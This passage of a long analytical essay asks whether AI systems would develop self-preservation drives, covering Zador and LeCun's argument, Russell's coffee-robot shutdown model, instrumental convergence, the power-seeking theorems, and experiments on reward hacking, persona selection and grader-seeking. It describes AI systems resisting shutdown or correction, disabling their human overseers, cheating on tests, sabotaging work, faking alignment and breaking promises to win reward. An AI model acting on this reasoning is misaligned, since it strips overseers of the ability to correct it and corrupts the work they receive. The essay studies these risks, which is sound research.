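Zador came closer to the argument about drives in the 2024 interview, where he told Middlebrooks that much of animal behaviour, including human behaviour, "derives from deep, innate drives". The bottleneck gives no reason to doubt this. For a drive like thirst, the genome has to specify a few kinds of cell, what they respond to and roughly what they make the animal do, which should take a tiny fraction of 6 billion bits. But this doesn't show that innate circuits are the only possible source of drives, because Zador's evidence is about how animals get their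 behaviour, and AI systems get theirs differently.

In BeamRider, for example, the researchers used the game score as the reward during training. The genomic network stored the skill that this training produced, not the reward function, and the network it generated shot at enemies from its first game. This behavior resembles a drive to score points, though it is very narrow and nothing like hunger. It came from training on reward, without anyone designing a circuit for it.

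### Training as "supervised evolution"

One passage of the 2019 paper is hard to reconcile with the essay that followed it. Zador describes an animal's abilities as the product of two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution changes the genome over many generations, which he calls a kind of reinforcement algorithm with the number of offspring as the reward. In the inner loop, each animal learns from its own experience.

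An artificial network usually starts with random weights and inherits nothing, so its training has to accomplish what evolution and individual learning do together in animals. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

In the essay, Zador and LeCun argue that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. But if training corresponds to evolution, AI has also gone through a selection process. The training algorithm keeps changes to the weights that improve the score, much as natural selection keeps changes to the genome that lead to more descendants.

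The two positions can be reconciled if the essay says that AI was never selected *for survival*, instead of that it was never selected at all. Zador and LeCun could more plausibly defend this narrower premise. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct because it rewarded survival. A network that labels photographs does not score better for wanting to stay switched on, so there is no obvious reason its training would produce that want.

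The revised premise is also weaker, because it depends on what a system's training rewards, while the original would apply to every AI system regardless of training. On some tasks, a system might score better if it kept itself running. Zador and LeCun do not consider that possibility in the essay.

A difference between training and evolution also weakens the essay's conclusion. As Zador points out, evolution can change the brain's wiring only indirectly, through the genome. That makes it hard for evolution to attach a fear to something an animal has to learn about, such as death. A training algorithm changes the weights directly, and can keep doing so after the network has learned what shutdown means. If avoiding shutdown improved the network's score, the genomic bottleneck would not prevent training from reinforcing that behavior.

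The bottleneck also doesn't limit what a language model can learn about human wants. In his slides, Zador attributes human success mainly to culture, which he says "breaks the genomic bottleneck" by passing on knowledge that genes could not hold. Much of that culture is written down, and language models train on an enormous amount of it.

### How Zador's forecasts have turned out

In 2019 Zador wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. He was right about the systems of the time, but nobody could reasonably say the same of those in late 2026. Zador, Fellous and colleagues acknowledge in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that AI can pass medical licensing exams, write publishable prose and produce working software.

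Zador admitted to Middlebrooks that he did not expect this. Until the week he first tried ChatGPT, he was telling people at DeepMind and Google that a language model could never be any good without grounding, meaning a connection between its words and experience of the physical world. They told him that such models already worked. For a while he could still expose the problem by asking what would go wrong if you made shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti. GPT-3.5 failed this question, but GPT-4 could explain the difficulty at length.

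The success of language models also counts against the 2019 paper's broader closing claim that a machine able to do what people do would have to follow the brain's design principles. Zador now says that transformers, the type of network behind language models, have very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in a brain. AI systems also acquired language and reasoning before matching a mouse's intelligence, whereas Zador had proposed matching a mouse first, after which human intelligence might be only a small step away.

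Zador's doubts about scaling, which means training larger networks on more data, were mostly about physical skills, and his predictions have held up better there. In 2019 he wrote that nobody could build a machine that builds a nest, stalks prey or loads a dishwasher, and that scaling up existing methods did not seem to be enough.

Robots can now do some household chores, but they are a long way behind language models:

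- ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports a company's account of a robot that loads washers, folds towels, chops vegetables and stocks shelves.
- DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, treats folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots have yet faced, and one they are only now working out.
- In MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), a reporter lets a humanoid robot clean an apartment, while people at its maker's headquarters a few miles away watch the video and operate it remotely.
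- Experts told CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that it will be years before such robots are widely used at home.

Zador and colleagues overstate AI's limits when they write that it "cannot interact with the physical world". Later in the article, they cite legged robots that walk over natural terrain and drones that race at champion level. In their conclusion, they use the more accurate phrase "limited ability to interact robustly".

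It is also unclear why robots are behind. Zador's explanation is that movement and perception evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and that AI lacks the structure this produced. A simpler explanation is that robots lack data. Language models could learn from the internet, but as MarketWatch points out, no archive records how hard to press on a mop. Robot companies are now trying to collect such data, and the maker of the cleaning robot charges little for its service because it also uses customers' homes for training. If robots become dependable once they have enough data, Zador will have been wrong about scaling here too, but his case will look much stronger if they still fail with unfamiliar objects.

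Zador still holds the general point. He told Middlebrooks he was betting that current methods may level off before they achieve what people want. In a March 2025 talk covered by SBU News' *Mind Brain Lecture*, he said that a century of better aeroplanes doesn't mean they will ever fly to the moon. The 2026 article lists three gaps that he and his colleagues think scaling alone is unlikely to close: physical skill, learning that continues after training, and efficient use of energy and data.

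In an April 2026 essay in The Transmitter, *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, Zador added that AI models can predict but have not yet learned to explain. His main evidence is a transformer that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to work out the forces between them, it produced nonsense. Because the model had learned only from orbits, its failure is weak evidence about models with much broader training.

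### Would Zador give robots drives?

Zador has become more interested in how to give machines goals. The usual way to combine several objectives is to multiply each by a fixed number and add them up. He told Middlebrooks that this is brittle and that animals balance objectives much better. A hungry animal looks for food, but if a predator appears, it flees, however hungry it is. He would like a robot that washes his dishes, avoids stepping on him and does something sensible if the house catches fire.

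Zador thinks engineers should copy the way animals trade goals off against one another, rather than the goals themselves. Survival could count for much less in a robot than it does in a person. He compares this to an ant, which tries to avoid dying but will readily sacrifice itself for its colony. He would still give survival some value, so that the robot avoids hazards such as lava pits.

In the 2026 article, Zador and colleagues go further and propose sensors for force, pressure and temperature that would make a robot pull back from harm, as pain does in animals. They also suggest that to explore and learn in complicated places, robots may need internal goal states like those that lead toddlers to seek food and comfort. The article has more than 30 authors, so parts of it may not reflect Zador's own view, but he was one of the three who drafted it.

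This is consistent with the 2019 essay, which acknowledges that people could build drives into AI. But it makes the essay less reassuring, because engineers may have good practical reasons to do so.

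## Would a goal-directed machine protect itself without a survival drive?

A machine without a built-in survival drive might still protect itself because, as Hinton argues, it has to survive to achieve what people asked of it. This is the main objection to Zador and LeCun's essay, and it predates the essay by about a decade.

### Survival as a means to an end

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, acquire resources, and protect themselves and their goals from interference. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He concluded that even a system with a harmless goal could do harm unless its designers were careful.

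Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and stated it more exactly: some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends into the future has a reason to preserve itself, because if it still exists later, it can often do things that make the goal more likely to be achieved. The agent does not have to value survival for its own sake, and Bostrom expects that designers could build agents that don't.

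Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because not doing it would get in the way of other things they want.

Bostrom thinks that, for software, keeping the same goal may matter more than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops if another carries on with the same goal. But if someone changes the goal, no copy will work towards the old one. An agent may therefore have a stronger reason to resist correction than to resist being switched off.

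### Russell's coffee robot

LeCun posted a link to the essay on Facebook in 2019, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. A blog post later reproduced the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Elliot Olds, a commenter, began by saying that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would end its earnings. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, then said that a toy model was enough to prove the point.

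Russell's model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and the rewards. The robot gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot's best plan must include pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off.

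Let *p* be the probability that someone switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and *q* the probability that pressing the button to prevent this makes the task fail in some other way. If the coffee is worth 1 and nothing else can go wrong, the expected value is 1 − *p* if the robot leaves the human alone and 1 − *q* if it presses the button. The robot therefore presses the button whenever *q* is less than *p*.

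- With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot presses it.
- With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.05, leaving the human alone is still worth 0.99, but pressing the button is worth only 0.95, so the robot does nothing.

Russell's example is the first case, because his button always works and has no side effects. His robot has no fear of death and no wish for power. On those assumptions, his conclusion follows from simple arithmetic, and he is right that a machine does not need an instinct in order to protect itself.

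Zador's reply was about the size of *q*. He questioned whether switching off the human was the best solution. Unless the robot is omnipotent, he argued, attacking people is risky because they may retaliate or build well-armed "protector robots" to stop it, so *q* could be much larger than *p*. If the robot is omnipotent, it has endless other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638.

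Russell answered that he had only described the best plan in the model he had defined. He added that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Russell's argument is stronger. Zador gives good reasons to doubt that a robot would choose violence, but his force field is itself a form of self-protection, with a very low *q*.

Zador's argument works best for a weak robot surrounded by people who can stop it. The better a robot is at planning, the more likely it is to find a way to stay on without endangering the task. Longer tasks also make *p* larger. If there is a 1 percent chance each day that someone will switch the robot off, the chance over a 100-day project is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The robot would then be more likely to finish the project if it prevented shutdown, even if doing so ruined the project half the time.

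### LeCun's replies

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to design superintelligent machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

One argument was that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has brought the coffee, so people can then turn it off. This is true of tasks with a clear end, but Olds's stock-market AI would never finish its task. Even when a task does end, people are most likely to want to stop a robot while it is still working, because they have noticed it doing something wrong.

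LeCun's main reply was that designers would add safeguard terms to the objective. In the coffee example, this could be a penalty, *c*, for interfering with the human. The robot would then interfere only if *p* − *q* were greater than *c*. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0, any penalty above 0.01, or a hundredth of the value of a coffee, would stop it. He compared leaving out such terms to building cars without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid.

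Knowing what to penalise is difficult. A penalty for pressing the button does not cover a force field, or a lie that persuades the human to leave the room. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many such caveats to add each one to the objective.

Russell argued that companies already give machines the wrong objectives, for example when social media systems choose posts to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. LeCun thought this showed that people correct bad objectives when problems appear. Russell thought it proved his point, since a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

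Both readings are fair, but neither settles whether people could still correct a system much more capable than Facebook's. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to doubt that they could, because such a system might try to keep its objective. LeCun expected machines to be easier to correct than people, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly. As a last resort, he suggested building a second AI solely to neutralise the first, and he thought the second would always win if it had similar computing power.

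Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, moderated the discussion. He thought the main question was whether people can give machines objectives that match human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell was not, given the possible consequences of failure.

By this stage, LeCun was arguing that engineers would notice and prevent self-protection, which is a different argument from the essay's. He may well be right, but that depends on how good the engineers are, not on evolution.

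### Are instrumental goals weaker than hardwired ones?

LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired objectives. Otherwise, he argued, non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other. But orangutans are a poor test, because a largely solitary animal has little to gain from dominating others. Even an orangutan that reasoned perfectly about how to get fruit might not try to.

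The evidence on learned motives in animals is mixed. Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment and Liu and colleagues' sham-drinking experiment both fit LeCun's claim, since the animals' learned responses changed when they no longer matched their bodies' needs. But people will work for decades to earn money, which no inherited circuit can detect.

Elsewhere in the debate, LeCun himself relied on instrumental goals being strong. He said that laws restrain people by giving them instrumental goals, such as avoiding theft so as not to be punished. If such goals were generally weak, laws would not restrain people much.

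In a machine that plans by calculating expected reward, an instrumental goal such as preventing shutdown is only as strong as the threat that shutdown poses to the task. For the coffee robot, preventing shutdown is worth *p* − *q*, which is a hundredth of a coffee in Russell's case. In the 100-day project, it could be worth almost two-thirds of the project.

### A design with drives built in

In 2022 LeCun published a plan for more capable AI, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system would use a model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions, then choose actions that keep a cost low. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes this cost as a single number that represents the agent's discomfort. It comes from two modules:

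- **The intrinsic cost** measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the violation of a built-in rule. Engineers hardwire it, and training can't change it.
- **The critic** learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be in future.

This division is similar to the one Byrnes draws in the brain. The intrinsic cost corresponds to the steering subsystem, and the critic corresponds to the Thought Assessors.

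In a magazine article that LeCun quoted in the 2019 debate, a reporter summarised his earlier view that robots would not have human drives such as hunger and self-preservation. By 2022 he was proposing to build some of them into the intrinsic cost, the part of the agent that holds its basic drives. His suggestions include pain when something pushes too hard on a robot's body, hunger when its battery is low, and an instinctive fear of dangers such as extreme heat, along with curiosity, pleasure in human company and praise, and discomfort when people are in pain.

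In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes criticises LeCun's plan, arguing that hunger, pain and curiosity would each bring instrumental convergence back. For example, a robot that dislikes having a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if it suspects that people might not recharge it. Leaving out these drives would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and even a wish to design a better solar cell gives a machine reasons to want resources and control.

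LeCun would presumably answer that the social drives restrain the other drives, as they do in most people. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to write social drives as code. He imagines an attempt in which people score video clips for signs of joy, praise and company, a neural network learns to imitate the scores, and engineers install the network in the robot. Such a robot might score highly by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, as long as they kept thanking it. LeCun's paper is only a sketch, so he may have had something better in mind. Byrnes agrees that a solution probably exists, because human brains have one.

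The plan also partly conflicts with LeCun's statement in the 2019 debate that objectives must be easy to update when bad effects appear. In the 2022 paper, nobody can modify the intrinsic cost, even from outside, although another module can adjust it for different tasks. Keeping the cost fixed would stop the system from drifting towards bad behaviour, but it would also make a mistake in the original design much harder to correct.

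LeCun still wants machines that plan towards goals. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he wants people to be able to specify a target state and have the system search for actions that lead to it. He has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but he compares our relationship with them to an adviser's with PhD students who may be cleverer than the adviser, and says that "we will still be their boss". The interview is about science and contains little about safeguards, but Russell's argument applies to this kind of system. If being switched off would keep the system from reaching the target state, a good enough search will find ways to prevent the shutdown, unless the objective rules them out.

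### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Russell's model has one goal and a button that he put there himself. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner, whose essay on the genome and human values came up earlier, and several colleagues tried to show how common the result is.

Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or go through a door that leads to three rooms, and it can stay in any of the rooms forever. If its goal depends almost entirely on long-run reward, it should choose whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the best plan is to avoid shutdown. With 99 rooms, the share rises to 99 percent.

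Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this for Markov decision processes with suitable symmetries. They define an agent's power as, roughly, how well it could do on average across many possible reward functions. An agent with more options usually has more power, and an agent that has been shut down has no options left.

The theorems assume that the agent finds the best possible plan. The results about shutdown also require it to value distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. Most importantly, "most reward functions" refers to a count that weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally, so it does not show which goals a real system will have. In the example, a designer who wanted the robot to shut down could choose one of the 6 arrangements that favour shutdown.

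In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the theorems to training. They assumed that a system learns some reward function that works perfectly in the situations it trained on, and that all such functions are equally likely. In a new situation, a function that rewards shutdown more than carrying on is then no more likely than one with those rewards swapped. Under these assumptions, the system is less likely to shut down when there are more ways to carry on.

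In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) replies that trained systems generalise much better than Krakovna and Kramar assume. Someone who has learned not to steal does not need to be taught separately not to steal an albino snake. Their assumption implies that a system that had never encountered an unattended albino snake would be at least as likely to steal it as to walk away.

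Turner has come to a similar view of his own work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems, and calls his two papers "irrelevant counting arguments". He quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's comparison with arithmetic. Nearly all functions that correctly answer a set of training sums give wrong answers to other sums, yet neural networks trained on four-digit addition do learn to add. Training favours some functions heavily over others, so we can predict very little by counting the possible functions.

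Turner also thinks that reward mainly controls how strongly training adjusts the weights, and that it was a mistake to treat reward as a trained system's goal. LeCun made a related point in 2019, saying that existing systems were trained in advance to optimise an objective and then carried out their task without regard to that objective.

These criticisms concern which goals training produces, and they do not affect the argument about a machine that does plan to fetch the coffee. Turner still worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. A commenter asked him about training AI for a very long time on the results of its actions, until it learned to pursue outcomes in all kinds of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea and wrote, "You train for agency, you might well get agency". This exception is important because developers now use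 reinforcement learning to train models on whole tasks.

### Gallow's test with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom's definition conflates the claim that power, money or survival would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first.

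Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes that her desires are random, so that every outcome is equally likely to appeal to her. Given any two options, Sia is just as likely to prefer one as the other. When she has more options or a series of decisions, three biases appear:

- **Less left to chance.** Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results.
- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia can keep her desires and choose freely between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. That gives three possible outcomes, two of which require her to keep her desires. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps them two times in three.
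- **More choices later.** Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so nine times in ten she waits.

The bias towards more choices is close to Turner's result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If her desires are random, she will probably play, because more choices might follow. But Gallow designed this case so that only the dangerous option can lead to more choices. Being switched off normally leaves an agent with no choices, so the same bias would usually favour staying on.

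Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe, since an action can become more likely and still be unlikely. But he accepts that Sia might not let people shut her down to change her desires, and LeCun's safeguards depend on that kind of correction.

Random desires are also an unrealistic model of a trained system. Gallow knows this, and assumes them only because he takes Bostrom's argument to start there. He thinks researchers will learn more by studying what desires AI systems actually have, if any.

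### Thorstad's objection about other goals

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the same distinction as Gallow and adds that agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, staying switched on might help an AI with one goal but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. To predict that the AI will protect itself, we would need to know all its goals and how much weight it gives each one.

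Predicting a catastrophe takes much stronger premises. The AI would have to care so little about people that it would accept their permanent loss of power in pursuit of its goals. Thorstad thinks nobody has given good evidence for this. In the coffee robot example, he is arguing that *c* may be very large in a system that has learned human values.

*Fetch The Coffee!*, a response to the 2019 debate, suggests that a capable machine might get such values with almost no extra work. Its reasoning is much like Pinker's for thinking that such a machine would not take an order too literally. A robot that can work out that the coffee should not arrive frozen can probably also work out that killing someone along the way is unacceptable. A commenter replied that a machine can understand what people want without caring about it. A system that cared only about satisfying requests might breed new beings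 whose requests were easy to satisfy.

Thorstad's objection is strong against predictions of catastrophe, but weaker against the more modest claim that a machine will have some reason to protect itself. Extra goals do not usually cancel that reason. A robot with the goals of fetching coffee, keeping the kitchen clean and looking after its owner's health has three reasons to keep running. The goal that would make a difference is to stop when people ask.

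A 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this reply more precise. Thornley proves that an agent will reliably try to stop anyone pressing its shutdown button if it has consistent preferences, plans ahead, expects a better result if it keeps running, and cares about tampering with the button only because of the consequences. This applies to kind agents as much as to selfish ones, because a kind agent may expect to do more good if it stays on.

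Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to because it would then rather obey. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an AI evidence that something is wrong and makes any tampering an act of disobedience. An AI that cares about human wishes would therefore not be indifferent to tampering, so Thornley's theorem would not apply to it.

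This is a good answer to the theorem, but it works only if the AI cares about human wishes enough for them to outweigh the task. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who think training will fail to make the AI care that much. Experiments in which language models face shutdown are the most direct evidence so far.

Training can also remove the motive itself. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents, which collect coins on a small grid, to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one of Thorstad's examples, a run lasts two moves, but pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to get more coins, while an agent trained by the new method presses it only about half the time. Whether or not it presses the button, it collects as many coins as it can in the moves it has.

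Thorstad thinks this makes an agent less useful, because an agent can often do more good if it runs longer. He may be right, but Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from the same observation.

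## How could training produce drives that nobody wrote in?

Training might leave a system with a drive, meaning a lasting tendency to seek or avoid something, even though no engineer asked for one. A robot that resists shutdown only because it has coffee to fetch does not have a survival drive in this sense.

Training could produce such drives in four ways. A model might imitate people who have drives, turn a rewarded behaviour into a general habit, come to value a useful subgoal for its own sake, or descend from systems that outlasted their rivals. How likely each is depends partly on what training does to a network.

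### What reward does to a network

It seems natural that a system trained on reward would end up wanting reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is a mistake. The formula for REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, shows why. After the network takes an action, the algorithm changes its weights by

Δθ = α × *R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

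Here θ stands for the weights, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gave to action *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely, and the reward only determines how far to move them. The network doesn't receive *R* as an input, and the formula doesn't require it to represent rewards at all.

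Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens those computations. Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because it has learned to pursue tidiness, and seizing the button would only train it to press buttons.

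Turner argues that selecting the networks that get the most reward need not produce networks that seek reward, because evolution selected animals for passing on their genes but did not produce animals that aim to do so. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and that goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally.

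In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the argument to methods like REINFORCE, which include the usual ones for language models. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that many other learning algorithms do make reward the target. LeCun's 2022 design is probably an example, because its planner would choose actions by their predicted cost. Turner also wrote that he had not yet analysed what happens when the network is a language model. Unlike the robot, a language model has been trained on text about reward functions before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought.

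Even with these limits, the argument undermines the 2019 essay's description of an AI that pursues "the goals we set". If reward shapes a network without becoming its goal, developers can't tell what a system will pursue by reading its reward function.

### Imitating people who have drives

Turner says the same of the penalty used in pretraining, which does not by itself make a network want to predict text. The network acquires whatever computations improve its predictions, and much of the text is by or about people who want things.

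Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe in *The Persona Selection Model* how such wants could reach a chatbot. The pretrained network behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, and David gives her a lukewarm one. A network can't reliably continue stories like this unless it represents what the characters want. Marks and colleagues think that pretraining produces a network that can simulate a vast range of characters, or personas. Later training then selects and refines one of these, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

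Some of the evidence is behaviour that no developer would have rewarded. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seems to get worse when this happens. In another case, researchers wrote the first line of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which was about not revealing its secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI disaster.

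Better evidence comes from a 2026 experiment, cited by Marks and colleagues, in which Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining data. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding more descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better.

The persona account also explains why a model trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code in answer to simple programming requests began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues reason that someone who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious character more likely. Training on the same answers did not have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code, because someone who writes bad code on request is only being helpful. Researchers who examined GPT-4o after training of this kind found that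 the internal feature that most strongly controlled its misbehaviour also became active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

It is unclear how much of an AI system's behaviour this account covers. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between personas, for example to keep users engaged, even if no persona cares about engagement.

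One of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between two tasks, and let the model finish the user's sentence. Heads meant a harmless math problem about dice, a task Claude likes, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. In such tests, the pretrained network usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Later training had therefore produced a preference that affected even the words the model wrote for the user.

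Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour without a human character to copy, as it did in programs that learned Go from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training of this kind could make personas a less complete explanation of a model's behaviour. They did not notice this happening in 2025, although such training grew substantially that year.

Through imitation, a language model could acquire even motives that genes may be unable to specify, such as the fear of death itself. It learns about death from an enormous amount of writing by people who fear it. The model may only be learning to play a frightened character, but a persona that appears in nearly every conversation is at least stable.

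### When a rewarded behaviour becomes a habit

In a well-known 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the program as having learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays skilful in a new situation but uses its skill for something its designers did not intend.

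Running to the right is a very narrow habit. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains why training might favour broader ones. It treats a network as a collection of patterns that compete for influence over its behaviour. A pattern gains influence when it leads to actions that training rewards. A general rule such as "do whatever passes the tests" can gain influence on every programming task, while a rule that helps with only one kind of task gains influence only on that task. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn general patterns instead of memorising each text. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a set of narrow habits might score just as well.

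Some of the strongest evidence for broad habits comes from reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in how people grade its work. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training that could be cheated in those ways. The model learned to cheat. It also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims, none of which the tasks rewarded.

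Imitation may explain much of this result, which looks like a rewarded behaviour growing into a general disposition. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely stopped the other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated and was still rewarded. The reward alone therefore did not determine what the model learned. The persona account explains the difference well, because cheating with permission is not evidence of bad character.

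The spread is also not inevitable. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on many programming tasks that allowed cheating, without first giving them documents about how to cheat. Both learned to cheat, including on some unfamiliar tasks, but showed almost no other misbehaviour. The researchers suspected that the models had learned a set of tricks instead of a general drive. The misbehaviour may have stayed limited because the models had not been given text that treats cheating as a single trait, or because the training was too weak.

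Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that cheating carried over to a new task without any training. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so an honest program had to fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

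Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In a separate experiment, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour in networks of 256 agents, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

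These experiments never changed the models' weights, so they can't show reinforcement turning into a habit. They show that a few lines of text can produce a tendency that lasts about as long as the conversation, too briefly to count as a drive-like disposition. How developers trained a model probably matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

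### Do models start to seek the reward itself?

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's set, the grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python), while OpenAI's leaders preferred ordinary loops. In the second copy's set, these preferences were reversed. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy uses comprehensions minus how often the second does. If the first used them 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the gap would be 60 percentage points. A model that sided with OpenAI's leaders would have a negative gap.

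The researchers ran this test at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, stayed near zero. Training on cheating also widened the grader gap, from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in Redwood's version, although Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

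The model's honesty also came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it could not finish its task without it. Its belief about the grader affected whether it kept the promise much more in a late version of the model than in an early one.

In another case, a late version was asked for a random odd number but saw stray text suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4. This is close to choosing reward over the task, which Turner said trained systems would not reliably do. OpenAI has also reported that, by the end of this kind of training, some of a model's reasoning about how people were testing it was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an evaluation.

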